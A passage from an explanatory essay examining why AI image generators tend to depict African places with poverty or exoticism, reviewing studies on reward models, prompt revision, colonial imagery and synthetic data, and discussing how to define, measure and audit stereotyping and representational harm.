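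Tuning an image generator to match people's predicted preferences narrows its range further. The predictions come from reward models, programs that estimate how much people will like a picture or how well it fits the prompt. A tuned generator may settle on whatever the reward models score highly, such as a single style or heavy overexposure, according to *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

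Reward models also have gender and ethnicity biases, which *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces to the human picture choices they are trained on. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how raising a picture's reward-model score changes the picture. They started with pictures of people from particular groups and prompts that mentioned no race, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", then adjusted the starting noise to raise the score. After this adjustment with two of the reward models, ImageReward and HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures of Black people as white.

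That result explains why Black people are missing from images made with neutral prompts better than it explains why African scenes look poor. A finding about VQAScore, a reward model that rates how well a picture fits its text, is more relevant. It tended to rank pictures of white people above pictures of Black people for positive descriptions, and below them for negative ones. Tuning an image generator with such a score could strengthen links like the one Midjourney made between HIV and Black patients. But Abdel Magid and colleagues found this preference in the scores for existing pictures, not in the output of a tuned model.

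Models can default to images of deprivation without tuning. Stable Diffusion v1.3, which dates from 2022, before ImageReward and HPS existed, already produced pictures of dilapidated Indian cars. A narrower range of pictures doesn't always mean pictures of poverty either, since FLUX.1's were uniform but affluent. Guidance and tuning can explain why a model keeps producing one kind of picture, but there must be another reason why that picture shows poverty.

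### What prompt revision adds

Urman and colleagues studied prompt revision, a step absent from most of this research, which used open models. Their test set, WORLDVIEW, starts with 280 short English prompts, 20 in each of 14 areas such as housing, work, religion and policing. They translated each prompt and added a place, so one prompt was the Italian for "a living room in Italy". They did this for 31 pairings of language and place, covering 15 languages, which made 8,960 prompts including the originals. They sent them all to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 and collected the revised versions.

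Their markedness score measures how far the addition of a place changes the revised prompt. Software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is

markedness = 1 − cosine similarity (revised prompt without a place, revised prompt with the place)

A score of 0 means that the software detected no difference in meaning between the two revised prompts. The United States scored lowest in all three products, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, prompted in Finnish, scored highest, at up to 0.47, with Middle Eastern and North African places close behind. Urman and colleagues conclude that America is the closest to a default in these products. Language could account for some of the gap, since the American and British prompts were in English, like the baseline, while most of the others were translations. A high score is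 also not a fault in itself, because a living room in Cairo ought to differ from one in Ohio.

The flattening score looks for a small vocabulary that appears whatever the topic. It is the average of two shares:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of inserted words that are distinctive of the place. Spread is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. If 20% of the words are distinctive and at least one of the top ten appears in 90% of the prompts, the score is 0.55, the same as Finland's score in Swedish with GPT Image. The US, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

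These scores don't show whether the inserted words suggest wealth or poverty, so the words themselves matter more for African subjects. Cameroon, in French, is the only sub-Saharan case. Its most distinctive words included "tropical", "rainforest" and "textile" in DALL-E 3, "vegetation", "wax" and "loincloth" in GPT Image, and "plantain", "mango" and "mud" in Imagen. "Loincloth" may well be a translation error. GPT Image returned about half of its revised prompts in languages other than English, which the researchers machine-translated, and the French word *pagne* can mean either a loincloth or an everyday wrap of printed cloth. Apart from "mud", little in the list suggests deprivation. The words present an exotic image of a lush, rural and traditionally dressed country.

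Individual prompts for North Africa show the same pattern. DALL-E 3 revised a prompt for a person doing sports in Egypt to describe a runner beside the Nile with pyramids in the background. Imagen revised a prompt for a person dressed for a party in Morocco to specify silk, gold embroidery, elaborate jewellery and a "lavish Moroccan-style riad". A picture made from that text would probably score well for affluence.

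To find out whether revision changes the pictures, the researchers gave the original prompts and GPT Image's revised versions to two open models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, with all other settings the same. They again compared the words in a vision-language model's descriptions of the pictures. They used only English prompts, for the US, the UK, Australia and India.

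| Place and image model | Word in the description | Original prompts | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, FLUX.2-dev | desert | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| UK, SDXL Lightning | union (as in Union Jack) | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| US, FLUX.2-dev | suburban | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| India, FLUX.2-dev | kurta | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| India, SDXL Lightning | doorway | 19.7% | 5.9% |
| India, SDXL Lightning | unpaved | 6.7% | 0.0% |

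Only the prompt differed, so the comparison shows that revision caused these changes. Revision significantly increased markedness in every case except India with SDXL Lightning, where the pictures were already heavily marked. Average flattening also rose, from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 with FLUX.2-dev. Some individual values are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so the researchers seem to have added the shares here. The direction of the change is more reliable than the size of the scores. A smaller follow-up on Switzerland, with prompts in German, French and Italian, found that revision had an effect beyond that of language.

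India is the most informative case for where the default to poverty comes from. With SDXL Lightning, 6.7% of the pictures from the original prompts showed unpaved ground, or about 18 of 269, and none from the revised prompts did. "Barefoot" was also distinctive only with the original prompts, while "marigold" and "rickshaw" became distinctive with the revised ones. The signs of poverty came from the image model, and revision replaced some of them with colourful details. If the same happened for Nigeria, audits of open models would overstate how much poverty commercial products depict and understate how much they exoticise.

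That is an inference from a few words, one country and one image model, and the controlled comparison included no African countries. The study shows that prompt revision can create stereotypes, but not that it makes pictures of Africa look poor. The few examples available suggest that it more often makes them look picturesque.

### The colonial and humanitarian archive

Historians and social scientists often give a different kind of explanation, that models repeat what colonial photographers, missionaries and aid agencies chose to show. In *'We can see a savage'*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) tested how a model describes images from that record by having Midjourney caption 100 archival photographs of "human zoos". In these exhibitions, common in Europe and the United States from the 1870s to the 1930s, organisers displayed colonised people to suggest that Western societies were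 superior. The team collected more than 3,800 captions and read them for five kinds of harm.

| Theme | What the captions did | Share of captions |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | ignored or flattened people's practices and identities | 54.5% |
| Essentialism | reduced individuals to ethnic types | 41.6% |
| Othering | made people seem exotic or strange, for example by calling wedding clothes a "costume" | 28.4% |
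| Infantilisation | presented people as childlike or in need of guidance | 26.8% |
| Dehumanisation | described people as animals or objects | 11.1% |

The shares add up to 162%, so many captions had more than one of these faults. Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues call the pattern a "colonial gaze", meaning the captions described people from the colonisers' point of view. They point out that the training material also included modern scholarship criticising such exhibitions, yet the captions still resembled the organisers' descriptions.

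The study shows that Midjourney can reproduce colonial language when it captions colonial photographs. Those photographs were staged to make people look primitive, so some of the language could reflect what they show. Captioning is also the reverse of generating pictures, so a model might describe a 1900 exhibition in the language of the time and still draw a modern clinic when a user asks for one.

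Old pictures can influence a model only through its training data and captions, so the historical and technical explanations are compatible. Scarce data, guidance and tuning would narrow the pictures of any poorly covered country, whatever its past. If the archive also matters, the pictures should repeat particular roles and compositions, such as a white helper, a child without parents or an elephant near a clinic. Nano Banana Pro's white volunteers and charity logos fit this prediction well, since a shortage of African photographs would not by itself put a logo in the picture.

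The explanations also lead to different predictions about adding more African pictures to the training data. If the problem is scarcity, a thousand pictures from aid appeals should help about as much as a thousand from family albums in Accra. If the problem is the kind of pictures in the archive, the aid pictures should help little or make matters worse. Training one copy of a small model on each set would test this.

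The archive explains other results less well. In *GeoDiv*, images of Colombia were in the same poorest-looking group as images of Nigeria, although Africa dominates the British aid appeals that researchers have counted. Midjourney nearly always drew British slave traders as Black, which a model that simply repeated the historical record would not have done. An association between the word "slave" and Black people in captions explains that result better. The archive probably helps determine which African scenes seem typical, especially when the prompt mentions help, illness or charity, but there is less reason to think it determines details such as the type of road under a car.

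### Synthetic pictures as training data

The default could also reinforce itself. If people publish synthetic pictures of poor African villages, including on stock-image sites, and developers later collect them from the web, new models would learn the stereotypes of earlier ones. African countries would be especially exposed because there are so few real pictures of them. If 5,000 synthetic pictures of each country were added to its Flickr pictures with map coordinates, they would make up 41% of the total for Sierra Leone but only 4% for Switzerland.

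Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, simulated one round of training new models on an earlier model's pictures. They took about 2.8 million captioned pictures and replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and finally all of them with ones that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from the same captions. They then trained new models on each version and measured bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone. Bias rose on some measures and fell on others. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why it did not rise consistently: the original pictures may already have had much the same biases, and Stable Diffusion's blurred faces may have kept the new models from learning about the people in them.

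The second reason is not very reassuring now that image models draw sharp faces. The new models in the experiment also matched pictures with text or wrote captions, rather than generating pictures. The researchers did not measure poverty or place, and they reused the original captions, whereas a stock-image seller might write "poor African child" many thousands of times. Earlier work by Taori and colleagues, which they cite, found that repeated rounds of training on generated data could worsen a dataset's biases. The loop is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that synthetic pictures of Africa have made a later image generator more likely to draw poverty.

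## When a picture of poverty is a stereotype

Nigeria is poorer than Japan, so a model that shows more poverty in Nigeria may be accurate. Knowing where the model's default comes from isn't enough to tell whether it is accurate, because training data and settings could produce either a correct or a distorted picture.

Some social psychology supports this objection. Jussim et al. (2018), in *Unasked Questions*, grant that some stereotypes are inaccurate but call stereotype accuracy "one of the largest and most replicable effects" in their field. Their evidence concerns people's beliefs about groups, not the output of image models. Still, it means that calling a picture a stereotype doesn't show that it is false.

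The audits mostly compare countries with each other and not with real conditions, which leaves them open to the objection that the images reflect real differences. Even an accurate model would show a gap in living conditions between Nigeria and Japan. The ideal in *GeoDiv* is an even spread of conditions, which would unrealistically require as many luxurious houses as moderate ones.

But accuracy justifies showing poverty only about as often as it occurs. If 40% of a country's homes are poor, an accurate set of ten pictures would include about four poor homes. An accurate model would also show some poor homes in Japan, yet Basu and colleagues found that pictures of Japan and India had the least varied ratings for wealth and upkeep.

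A critic who calls pictures of African poverty stereotyped may be making any of four complaints, each of which needs different evidence. Poverty may be more common in the pictures than in real life. The pictures may cover too narrow a range of conditions. They may show poverty because it sets a country apart from others, even though it is not typical there. Or they may suggest that people are poor because of who they are.

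### Comparing pictures with real figures

The most direct way to test the first complaint comes from Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*. They define a stereotype score for a feature as

stereotype score = max(0, share in the pictures − share in reality)

The score counts only an excess of the stereotyped feature. A model that drew nearly all doctors as women would be biased, but it would score zero for the stereotype that doctors are men.

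They generated 2,000 pictures of people for each nationality with each of three models, and reported scores for Iranians, Indians and Mexicans. They used a language model to suggest features to look for, and CLIP to check each picture for them.

| Feature | Real share used | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian with a turban | 0.2% | 27.3% | 69.0% | 38.2% |
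| Iranian with a beard | 34% | 96.6% | 99.7% | 83.5% |
| Indian with a turban | 2% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Mexican with a moustache | 25% | 77.8% | 34.1% | 84.7% |
| Mexican with a sombrero | 50% | 56.6% | 17.6% | 58.6% |

The models are plainly inaccurate about Iranian turbans. CLIP was right about hats in 96% of a large set of celebrity photographs, and a 4% error rate could not turn 0.2% into 69%.

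The sombrero figures are much weaker. Where statistics were hard to find, Dehdashtian and colleagues treated a feature as a matter of choice and assumed its real share was 50%. On that assumption, Stable Diffusion 3 gets a score of zero even though it put sombreros on 17.6% of the Mexicans it depicted. If the real share were 1%, the score would be 16.6 points. They also report lower scores for countries with more internet users, but they compared only three countries, and chance alone would produce that order one time in six. If the pattern held more widely, many African countries would have higher scores.

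None of the main scores covers an African nationality or measures poverty. To apply the method to the dirt roads in pictures of Nigerian cars, a researcher would need to know how common dirt roads are in Nigeria, measured either by length of road or by where cars are driven. If most roads are unpaved but most traffic uses the paved ones, a high share of dirt roads in the pictures could match the road network but far exceed the share of cars driving on them. Official poverty rates would not help much, because they measure income or spending, not what a home looks like. So neither the audits nor supporters of the accuracy objection have proved whether the pictures overstate poverty or show it accurately.

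### Why more variety can be less accurate

The second complaint, about range, can conflict with the first. FLUX.1's pictures of Iranians show much more varied headwear than real Iranians wear. If the only two categories are turban and no turban, the diversity score from *GeoDiv* would be 0.94 for the pictures and 0.01 for the real population. A developer who looked only at variety would count the excess turbans as an improvement.

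A model can also get the proportions right and still lack variety. Dehdashtian and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps showing the same male doctor and the same female doctor. Similarly, a model could show the right share of poor Nigerian homes by repeating one hut and one bungalow. To detect this problem, Dehdashtian and colleagues add a second measure of how much the pictures vary along a feature. Stable Diffusion 3 tended to score poorly on this measure for all three nationalities, even though it had reduced some of the stereotypes.

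### Distinctive features and typical ones

The third complaint has a precise form in economics. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, argue that people judge a group by the features that most distinguish it from another group. They call this quality representativeness and define it as a ratio:

representativeness = feature's frequency in the group / feature's frequency in the comparison group

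One example is the belief that people in Florida are old. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are over 65, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44. But people over 65 come to mind first because they are the age group most overrepresented in Florida compared with the United States as a whole. Similarly, people think of the Irish as red-haired, though only 10% are.

Some invented figures show how this could work for housing. Suppose that 40% of homes in one country are poor, compared with 5% in another:

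- poor housing: 40 / 5 = 8
- other housing: 60 / 95 ≈ 0.63

Poor housing is therefore far more representative of the first country, although most homes there are not poor. Suppose that people weight each kind of housing by its ratio when they picture the country. Poor housing then counts for 0.40 × 8 = 3.2 and other housing for 0.60 × 0.63 ≈ 0.38, so poor homes would make up about 89% of the mental picture instead of 40%.

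The distortion depends on the comparison. If 35% of homes in the second country were poor, the ratios would be 1.14 and 0.92, and poor homes would make up 45% of the mental picture, close to the truth. Bordalo and colleagues tested this in the laboratory by showing people the same group of everyday objects next to different comparison groups. People's estimates shifted towards the types of object that the new comparison made more distinctive. In surveys, Americans also exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans, more so on issues where the ratio is high.

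On this account, a stereotype often contains a "kernel of truth" because it starts from a real difference. This helps explain why arguments over pictures of Africa keep repeating without being resolved. One side points out that poverty is more common in Nigeria than in Japan, and the other that most Nigerians don't live the way the pictures show. Both statements are true with the invented figures.

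The theory describes human memory, so it does not automatically apply to image generators. But two of the possible causes of the default, selective captions and guidance, also favour what is distinctive. Guidance uses an estimate made without the prompt, which reflects the training pictures as a whole. Rich countries dominate those pictures, so guidance may in effect compare Nigeria with the rich world.

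The OASIS results only partly fit this explanation. Turbans are rare in Iran but presumably rarer in most other countries, and the models enormously exaggerated how common they are in Iran. When Dehdashtian and colleagues projected a finished picture from the first step of generation, it already seemed to show a turban and beard, even in runs whose final picture had neither. But turbans should also distinguish India from most other countries, and the models did not exaggerate them there. Distinctiveness alone therefore does not predict what a model will exaggerate. The phrases that best matched one cluster of FLUX.1's Iranian pictures included "Imam" and "Sheikh", so photographs of clerics may better explain the turbans.

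### Copying the data or exaggerating it

Another dispute is whether models exaggerate the biases in their training data or merely copy them. Seshadri and colleagues supplied the best-known argument for copying in 2023, when they compared gender imbalances in Stable Diffusion's pictures and its training data. Their measure was

amplification = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

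In their illustration, women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but 10% in the generated ones, so the amplification is 15 percentage points. But among training pictures whose captions don't mention gender, only 10% of the engineers are women, and the amplification is zero. When the team used the training captions as prompts, very little amplification remained.

This explains the imbalance but doesn't excuse it, because someone who asks for "an engineer" still gets a woman only one time in ten. As in the invented example of the Kenyan kitchens, a model can overstate poverty just by accurately copying the captioned pictures it was trained on. Knowing whether a model copies or exaggerates is more useful for deciding what to fix than for judging whether its pictures stereotype anyone.

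Seshadri and colleagues studied gender and occupations in two early models, so their work can't settle the question for places or for current models. Later studies of the problem include *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) and *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025). The second covers models that generate images without a prompt, so a mismatch between prompts and captions can't arise.

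### Whether a true generalisation can wrong someone

Philosophers disagree about whether a model's pictures could still be stereotypes if it showed poverty at exactly its real rate. In *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, Blum (2004) reserves the word for false or misleading generalisations that people hold on to despite contrary evidence. Blum rejects the idea that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth". "Nigerians live in shacks" implies that at least a large majority do, and the fact that more Nigerians than Japanese do is far from enough to support that. In Blum's view, the stereotype is misleading even though the comparison is accurate.

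In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, Beeghly argues that stereotypes can be true. One reason is that they are usually generics, statements such as "women are empathetic" that don't specify "all" or "most". Bosse (2022) makes the same observation about "bus drivers are grumpy". Beeghly cites the linguist Ariel Cohen, who distinguishes absolute generics, which are true if at least half the group has the feature, from relative generics, which are true if the feature is more common in the group than outside it. With the invented figures, "homes there are poor" is false as an absolute generic but true as a relative one.

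A picture also has no word for "most", so viewers can take one of a Nigerian shack as either kind of claim. Psychologists disagree about whether percentages can test a generic at all. In SPSP's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, Jussim dismisses a critique of this kind by the psychologists Bian and Cimpian, saying it ignores the data. The problem is less serious for image generators, because researchers can count the pictures even if nobody can say exactly what a single picture means.

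Beeghly's main example of the harm a true stereotype can do is *Nguyen v. INS*, a 2001 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld a citizenship law. The law made it harder for unmarried American fathers than for mothers to pass citizenship to children born abroad. Justice Kennedy held that this was not a stereotype, because mothers really do have a better chance of forming a bond with their children. Justice O'Connor replied that a stereotype can have empirical support and still be impermissible. The government deported Nguyen, who had lived with his father in Texas since he was six. Even if the generalisation was true, it was a poor guide to his father's relationship with him.

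Blum could accept most of this. He considers the high school drop-out rate among Latino students in the United States a valid generalisation. It does not entitle a teacher to treat a particular Latino student as likely to drop out, though it may be a reason to watch for early signs of trouble. So Blum and Beeghly agree that a true generalisation can lead to unfair treatment, and differ mainly over whether to call such a generalisation a stereotype.

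Blum finds three faults in all stereotyping, including the flattering kind: it hides people's individuality, hides variety within the group, and makes the group seem more different from others than it is. The first is the hardest to apply to AI pictures, because the people in them do not exist. It applies only if a viewer later makes assumptions about a real person, such as that a Nigerian colleague grew up in a hut. Beeghly's *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* also gives the objection about individuality a smaller role in explaining why stereotyping is wrong. The other two faults apply more directly, since a set of pictures can make a country look uniform and unlike other places even if no viewer meets anyone from it.

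Beeghly's own proposal is to treat stereotypes as "controlling" images, whose social function is to regulate how people see and treat a group. This takes account of power, which a comparison of percentages leaves out. But it is difficult to test on new pictures, because their effect on how people treat Africans may be unknown. Beeghly's later book argues that no single fault explains every wrongful case of stereotyping. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, raises a related problem, doubting that this theory gives people who disagree about a case any way to settle it.

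### When a picture suggests the wrong cause

The fourth complaint could apply even if pictures showed poverty exactly as often as it occurs. Beeghly discusses the philosopher Sally Haslanger's argument about the sentence "women are submissive". Under male domination it may be true that women defer to men more often, but the sentence suggests that they do so by nature. Likewise, a picture of a ragged family beside a hut, with no sign of war, prices or government policy, may suggest that poverty is just how these people live. The European code of 1989 guards against this through its guideline that aid agencies make causes apparent.

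Beeghly replies to Haslanger that people explain group differences in many ways, often by upbringing and social conditions, so we can't assume that a speaker has a false explanation in mind. The reply is at least as strong for pictures, which leave viewers free to supply their own explanation. Jussim makes a similar point but, according to Beeghly, concedes that his research "does not show that people correctly explain why group differences exist". To support this complaint, researchers would need to ask viewers why they think the people in the pictures are poor, because counting how often huts appear doesn't show how viewers explain the poverty.

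### A definition and four hard cases

A workable definition is that a set of pictures stereotypes a group if it shows a feature much more often than the feature occurs in reality, so that it seems to sum the group up. This keeps Blum's condition that a stereotype misleads, which an audit can test. The definition also covers sets that show too narrow a range of conditions, because leaving some out overstates how common the others are. A deprivation default is a stereotype only if the hardship it adds exceeds the real amount. By Beeghly's argument, though, pictures can pass this test and still do harm.

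An accurate photograph of a famine shows only that the people in it are starving, so it is not a stereotype by itself. It can contribute to a stereotype if an editor shows little else from the country. It can also mislead viewers about causes, as the BBC's 1984 film from Ethiopia did by playing down the war, although the suffering it showed was real.

A model that returned the Lagos skyline for every prompt about Nigeria would score zero for overstating poverty. It would score close to 100 for overstating glass towers, but only if the list of features included them. By the definition above, these pictures stereotype Nigeria, though in a flattering way, and they would be useless to someone who had asked for a village school.

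One picture of a smiling farmer is also harmless, but a model that showed mostly smiling farmers would be open to the same criticism as deliberate positivism. Blum considers positive stereotypes less objectionable than negative ones, other things being equal, but would still object that these pictures hide everyone who isn't a farmer. They might mislead viewers about the causes of poverty more than pictures of misery do, since a contented farmer outside a mud house can make poverty look like a chosen way of life.

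Every picture generated from the prompt "a poor family in Lagos" should show poverty. The pictures can still stereotype the family through details the prompt leaves open, such as whether the parents are present, whether anyone is working and whether a white visitor is helping. Comparing them with pictures of "a poor family in Glasgow" would be a useful start. If the Glasgow family sat together in a shabby flat and the Lagos pictures showed barefoot children alone on bare ground, part of the difference could be accurate, because poverty may be more severe in Lagos, but that would not explain why the parents were missing.

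## Representational harm and how to measure it

Pictures can mislead people about Lagos without harming anyone there. Critics who say that such pictures do harm rely on the idea of representational harm, which is harm done by how a group is depicted. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, trace the term to two conference contributions from 2017, a paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach and a talk by Crawford. The paper contrasted representational harm with allocative harm, which is the denial of a good or service. A bank's software does allocative harm if it turns down applicants because they are Nigerian. An image generator that fills its pictures of Nigerians with shacks may do representational harm by presenting Nigerians as lesser people.

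One kind of harm can lead to the other. Ugandan participants in *Back to the Communities* feared that pictures of their country would put off tourists and damage the economy. The same study describes a third kind, quality-of-service harm, in which a product works worse for some users than for others. For example, a Rohingya man from Myanmar had tried almost every AI platform and could not get a picture that looked Rohingya.

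### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure

Researchers usually divide representational harm into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, but Corvi and colleagues complain that the usual definitions are too loose to measure anything with. They propose stricter ones, written for text:

- A stereotyping statement treats the members of a group as like one another and unlike other people, and makes the shared feature a sign of truly belonging to the group.
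- A demeaning statement lowers a group by setting it apart, without making the feature a sign of belonging.
- An erasing statement ignores differences that matter, for instance by denying that a group exists or by treating two groups as the same.

The part about belonging is the least familiar, but it fits some depictions of Africa well. For example, the volunteering website that offered elephants as part of the "real Ghana experience" implied that Ghana without elephants was less Ghanaian.

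*Going PLACES* applied these three headings to pictures. Its clearest case of erasure came from the prompt "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery". The Ewe are an ethnic group in Ghana and neighbouring countries, but the model drew a white man operating on a sheep. The picture left out both the surgeon's ethnicity and the expertise of a Ghanaian doctor. An audit of wealth would miss this erasure because the picture shows no poverty.

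This scheme has no separate category for exoticism. Some of it resembles what Corvi and colleagues call othering, a form of demeaning in which a group seems "just really different from the rest of us", while some is closer to stereotyping, as when heavily patterned cloth marks a person as Nigerian. An audit that counts exotic pictures therefore needs its own definition of exoticism.

Under this scheme, replacing pity images with cheerful ones can also be harmful. Praising a group as brave in adversity counts as demeaning, because it reduces people to one flattering trait, and denying or playing down a group's suffering counts as erasure. By extension, a model that generated only resilient, smiling farmers could demean them, and one that generated only the Lagos skyline could erase the city's poor.

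Katzman and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, studied software that labels photographs and added two concerns, which *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) summarises. The first is imposing an identity on people without their consent. The second is reifying social groups, which means presenting the link between certain looks and a group as natural when it is a product of history and culture. Although nobody in a synthetic picture can object to being misidentified, an auditor who records a synthetic person as "white" is also inferring race from a face. The record should therefore say "appears white", and the coding rules should allow "unclear".

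### Harm in the picture or in its effects

Scholars disagree about where the harm occurs. Katzman and colleagues hold that a system does harm by helping to reproduce harmful social hierarchies, casting some groups as inferior and confining them to subordinate positions. Chien and Danks, whose 2024 paper Corvi and colleagues summarise, place the harm in people's minds. They list stress from feeling in danger or lacking control, and effects on how people understand identity and how they feel about themselves and their relationships with others.

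Corvi and colleagues try to connect the two views with speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in 1962. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" says some words, makes a request by saying them, and may cause someone to pass the salt. They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts, like the request, and the harm as an effect, like the salt being passed. They add that one effect, reinforcing a social hierarchy, happens when the system produces its output, while changes in beliefs and feelings can happen then or later.

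Suppose a user asks an image generator for pictures of a Nigerian village, gets four pictures of misery and closes the window before looking at them. On Chien and Danks's view, nobody was harmed, because nobody's state of mind changed. Corvi and colleagues' view seems to imply that the pictures still cemented a hierarchy. That is hard to accept if cementing a hierarchy means changing the world, since nothing outside the computer changed. Their account works better for pictures that someone sees or that developers later collect as training data. A defender of the depiction view could reply that an insult in an unopened letter is still an insult. That may be right, but the insult would then be wrong rather than harmful, since nobody has read it.

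Applying the theory to pictures is also difficult, as Corvi and colleagues partly acknowledge. They cover only language, and they look for particular acts instead of patterns across many outputs. One sentence is enough to claim that "Nigerians live in shacks", but a single picture of a shack doesn't make that claim, and the deprivation default appears only across many pictures. Corvi and colleagues expect their approach to extend to such cases with some adaptation.

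The two views call for different evidence. If the harm lies in the depiction, researchers can establish it by examining pictures, once they agree on a definition, but if it lies in the effects, they have to study people. Corvi and colleagues make this point about one proposed harm, the loss of people's ability to take part in public debate, which researchers could not measure from a system's outputs alone. Testing the claim that pictures of African poverty make viewers think less of Africans also requires studying people.

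### From a disputed idea to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that AI researchers should measure concepts such as representational harm the way social scientists have long measured democracy or ideology. They adapt a framework by Adcock and Collier with four levels: the broad concept with all its disputed meanings, one explicit definition, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting numbers. An instrument can be a set of instructions for human coders, software, or a rule for adding up scores.

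Critics complain that AI researchers often don't define stereotypes. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, are built on little more than a general idea of stereotypes and the judgments of paid crowdworkers. The crowdworkers have to decide for themselves difficult questions such as whether a true generalisation can be a stereotype. Blum and Beeghly disagree on that question, and a score that averages over the crowdworkers' unstated answers hides the disagreement.

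A written definition also lets more people take part. An aid worker in Nairobi can find fault with a definition of "white saviour image" without knowing how the software works, but would find the same fault much harder to spot in a table of scores.

Wallach and colleagues treat the validity of a measure as a matter of degree. They describe seven kinds of evidence for it and recommend gathering that evidence again whenever someone uses the measure in a new setting. Their example is demeaning text, but the method also suits images.

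### Counting white saviour images

Coders looking for white saviour images could answer five questions about each picture:

1. Does anyone give help, treatment or instruction?
2. Does that person appear white?
3. Do the people receiving help appear to be people of colour?
4. Are all of them passive, neither helping anyone nor working at the task themselves?
5. Is there no helper of colour?

A picture counts only if all five answers are yes. This rule excludes most of Midjourney's pictures from the 2023 test, which showed Black doctors with Black patients. It also excludes a picture of a white nurse working beside a Kenyan one, though some critics would want to count it if the white nurse stood in the centre and the Kenyan nurse only held the tray. Consulting such critics, and people who have appeared in aid pictures, helps check what Wallach and colleagues call content validity, which is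 whether the definition captures the important parts of the idea.

Further checks compare the coders' counts with other evidence. A second instrument, such as a vision-language model given the same five questions, should produce similar counts. The counts should not correlate too closely with how many pictures contain a white person or how many look poor, because those are different concepts. Coders should also find many white saviours among pictures made from the prompt "a white volunteer feeds African children" and almost none among pictures made from "a Kenyan nurse treating a Kenyan child".

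The last kind of evidence concerns what happens when people use the measure. A developer could bring the count to zero by removing the helper and leaving the passive children alone in the frame, but the result would still be a pity image.

Coders also have to agree with one another. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders judge whether each of 30 pictures is a white saviour image. Both answer yes for 27 and no for one, and they disagree on the other two, or 6.7% of the pictures. Since almost every answer is yes, chance would produce disagreement on only 12.7%, so alpha is 1 − 6.7/12.7 ≈ 0.47, a poor score for coders who agreed 93% of the time. If they then judged 30 pictures of Norwegian offices and agreed that none was a white saviour image, alpha for all 60 would rise to about 0.93, although their coding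 of the first 30 had not improved. An audit should therefore report the full count of agreements and disagreements beside the coefficient.

Chance also affects which pictures the model happens to produce. If 28 of 30 are white saviour images, the observed share is 93%. One standard formula for the uncertainty, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n the number of pictures and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from about 79% to 98%. With 280 out of 300 pictures, it would narrow to about 90% to 96%.

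The formula assumes that the pictures are independent of one another, which may be false for commercial products. The *Back to the Communities* team noticed that Google's Gemini gave unusually similar pictures for similar prompts within a short time, even to different users. They suspected that the product was reusing stored work but could not confirm it. If the 30 pictures carried only as much information as 10 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 63% to 99%. Spreading the runs over several days and accounts would help.

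Even a narrow confidence interval applies only to the prompt, model and period tested. It does not account for mistakes in labelling the images or for the results of a different prompt, such as "nurse visits a village".

### Four standards for a set of pictures

A figure of 93% seems too high, but most audits of poverty have no obvious correct figure to compare their results with. Researchers could compare the pictures with those of another country, with real conditions, with an even spread, or with what the people depicted consider acceptable. The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Suppose a model draws 100 homes in one country, and 60 are poor, 30 modest and 10 affluent. In reality, 40% of homes there are poor. For a richer country, the same model draws 10 poor homes in 100.

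| Standard | Compared with | Result in this invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | pictures of the richer country | 50 points more poor homes |
| Real-world shares | actual homes | 20 points too many poor homes |
| Full range | an even spread over the three levels | diversity score of 0.73 out of 1 |
| Judgement of those depicted | residents' opinions | unknown until someone asks them |

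Equal treatment can be measured without outside statistics, but applying it to poverty would require inaccurate images, because homes in rich and poor countries differ. It works much better for features that have no such reason to differ, such as whether children appear with their parents.

Using real-world shares directly addresses the accuracy objection, but statistics on what homes or roads look like are often missing. Basu and colleagues chose the full range to promote inclusivity. That suits a designer who wants varied pictures to choose from, but it suits a textbook less well because an even spread would make rare things look more common than they are.

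The judgement of those depicted is the only one of the four that can show whether a picture is insulting. An accurate picture can still demean someone, and the statistics would not reveal it. But residents may also approve of an inaccurate picture if it flatters them. Swiss participants in *Back to the Communities* said they took no offence at their stereotyped pictures because Switzerland itself promotes this idealised image, partly to attract tourists.

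For images of African subjects, auditors could sensibly compare the share showing poverty with real-world rates, apply a standard of equal treatment to who appears and who acts, and rely on local judgement of whether the result is degrading. They should choose their standards before seeing the images, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the result they hoped for.

### Asking the people depicted

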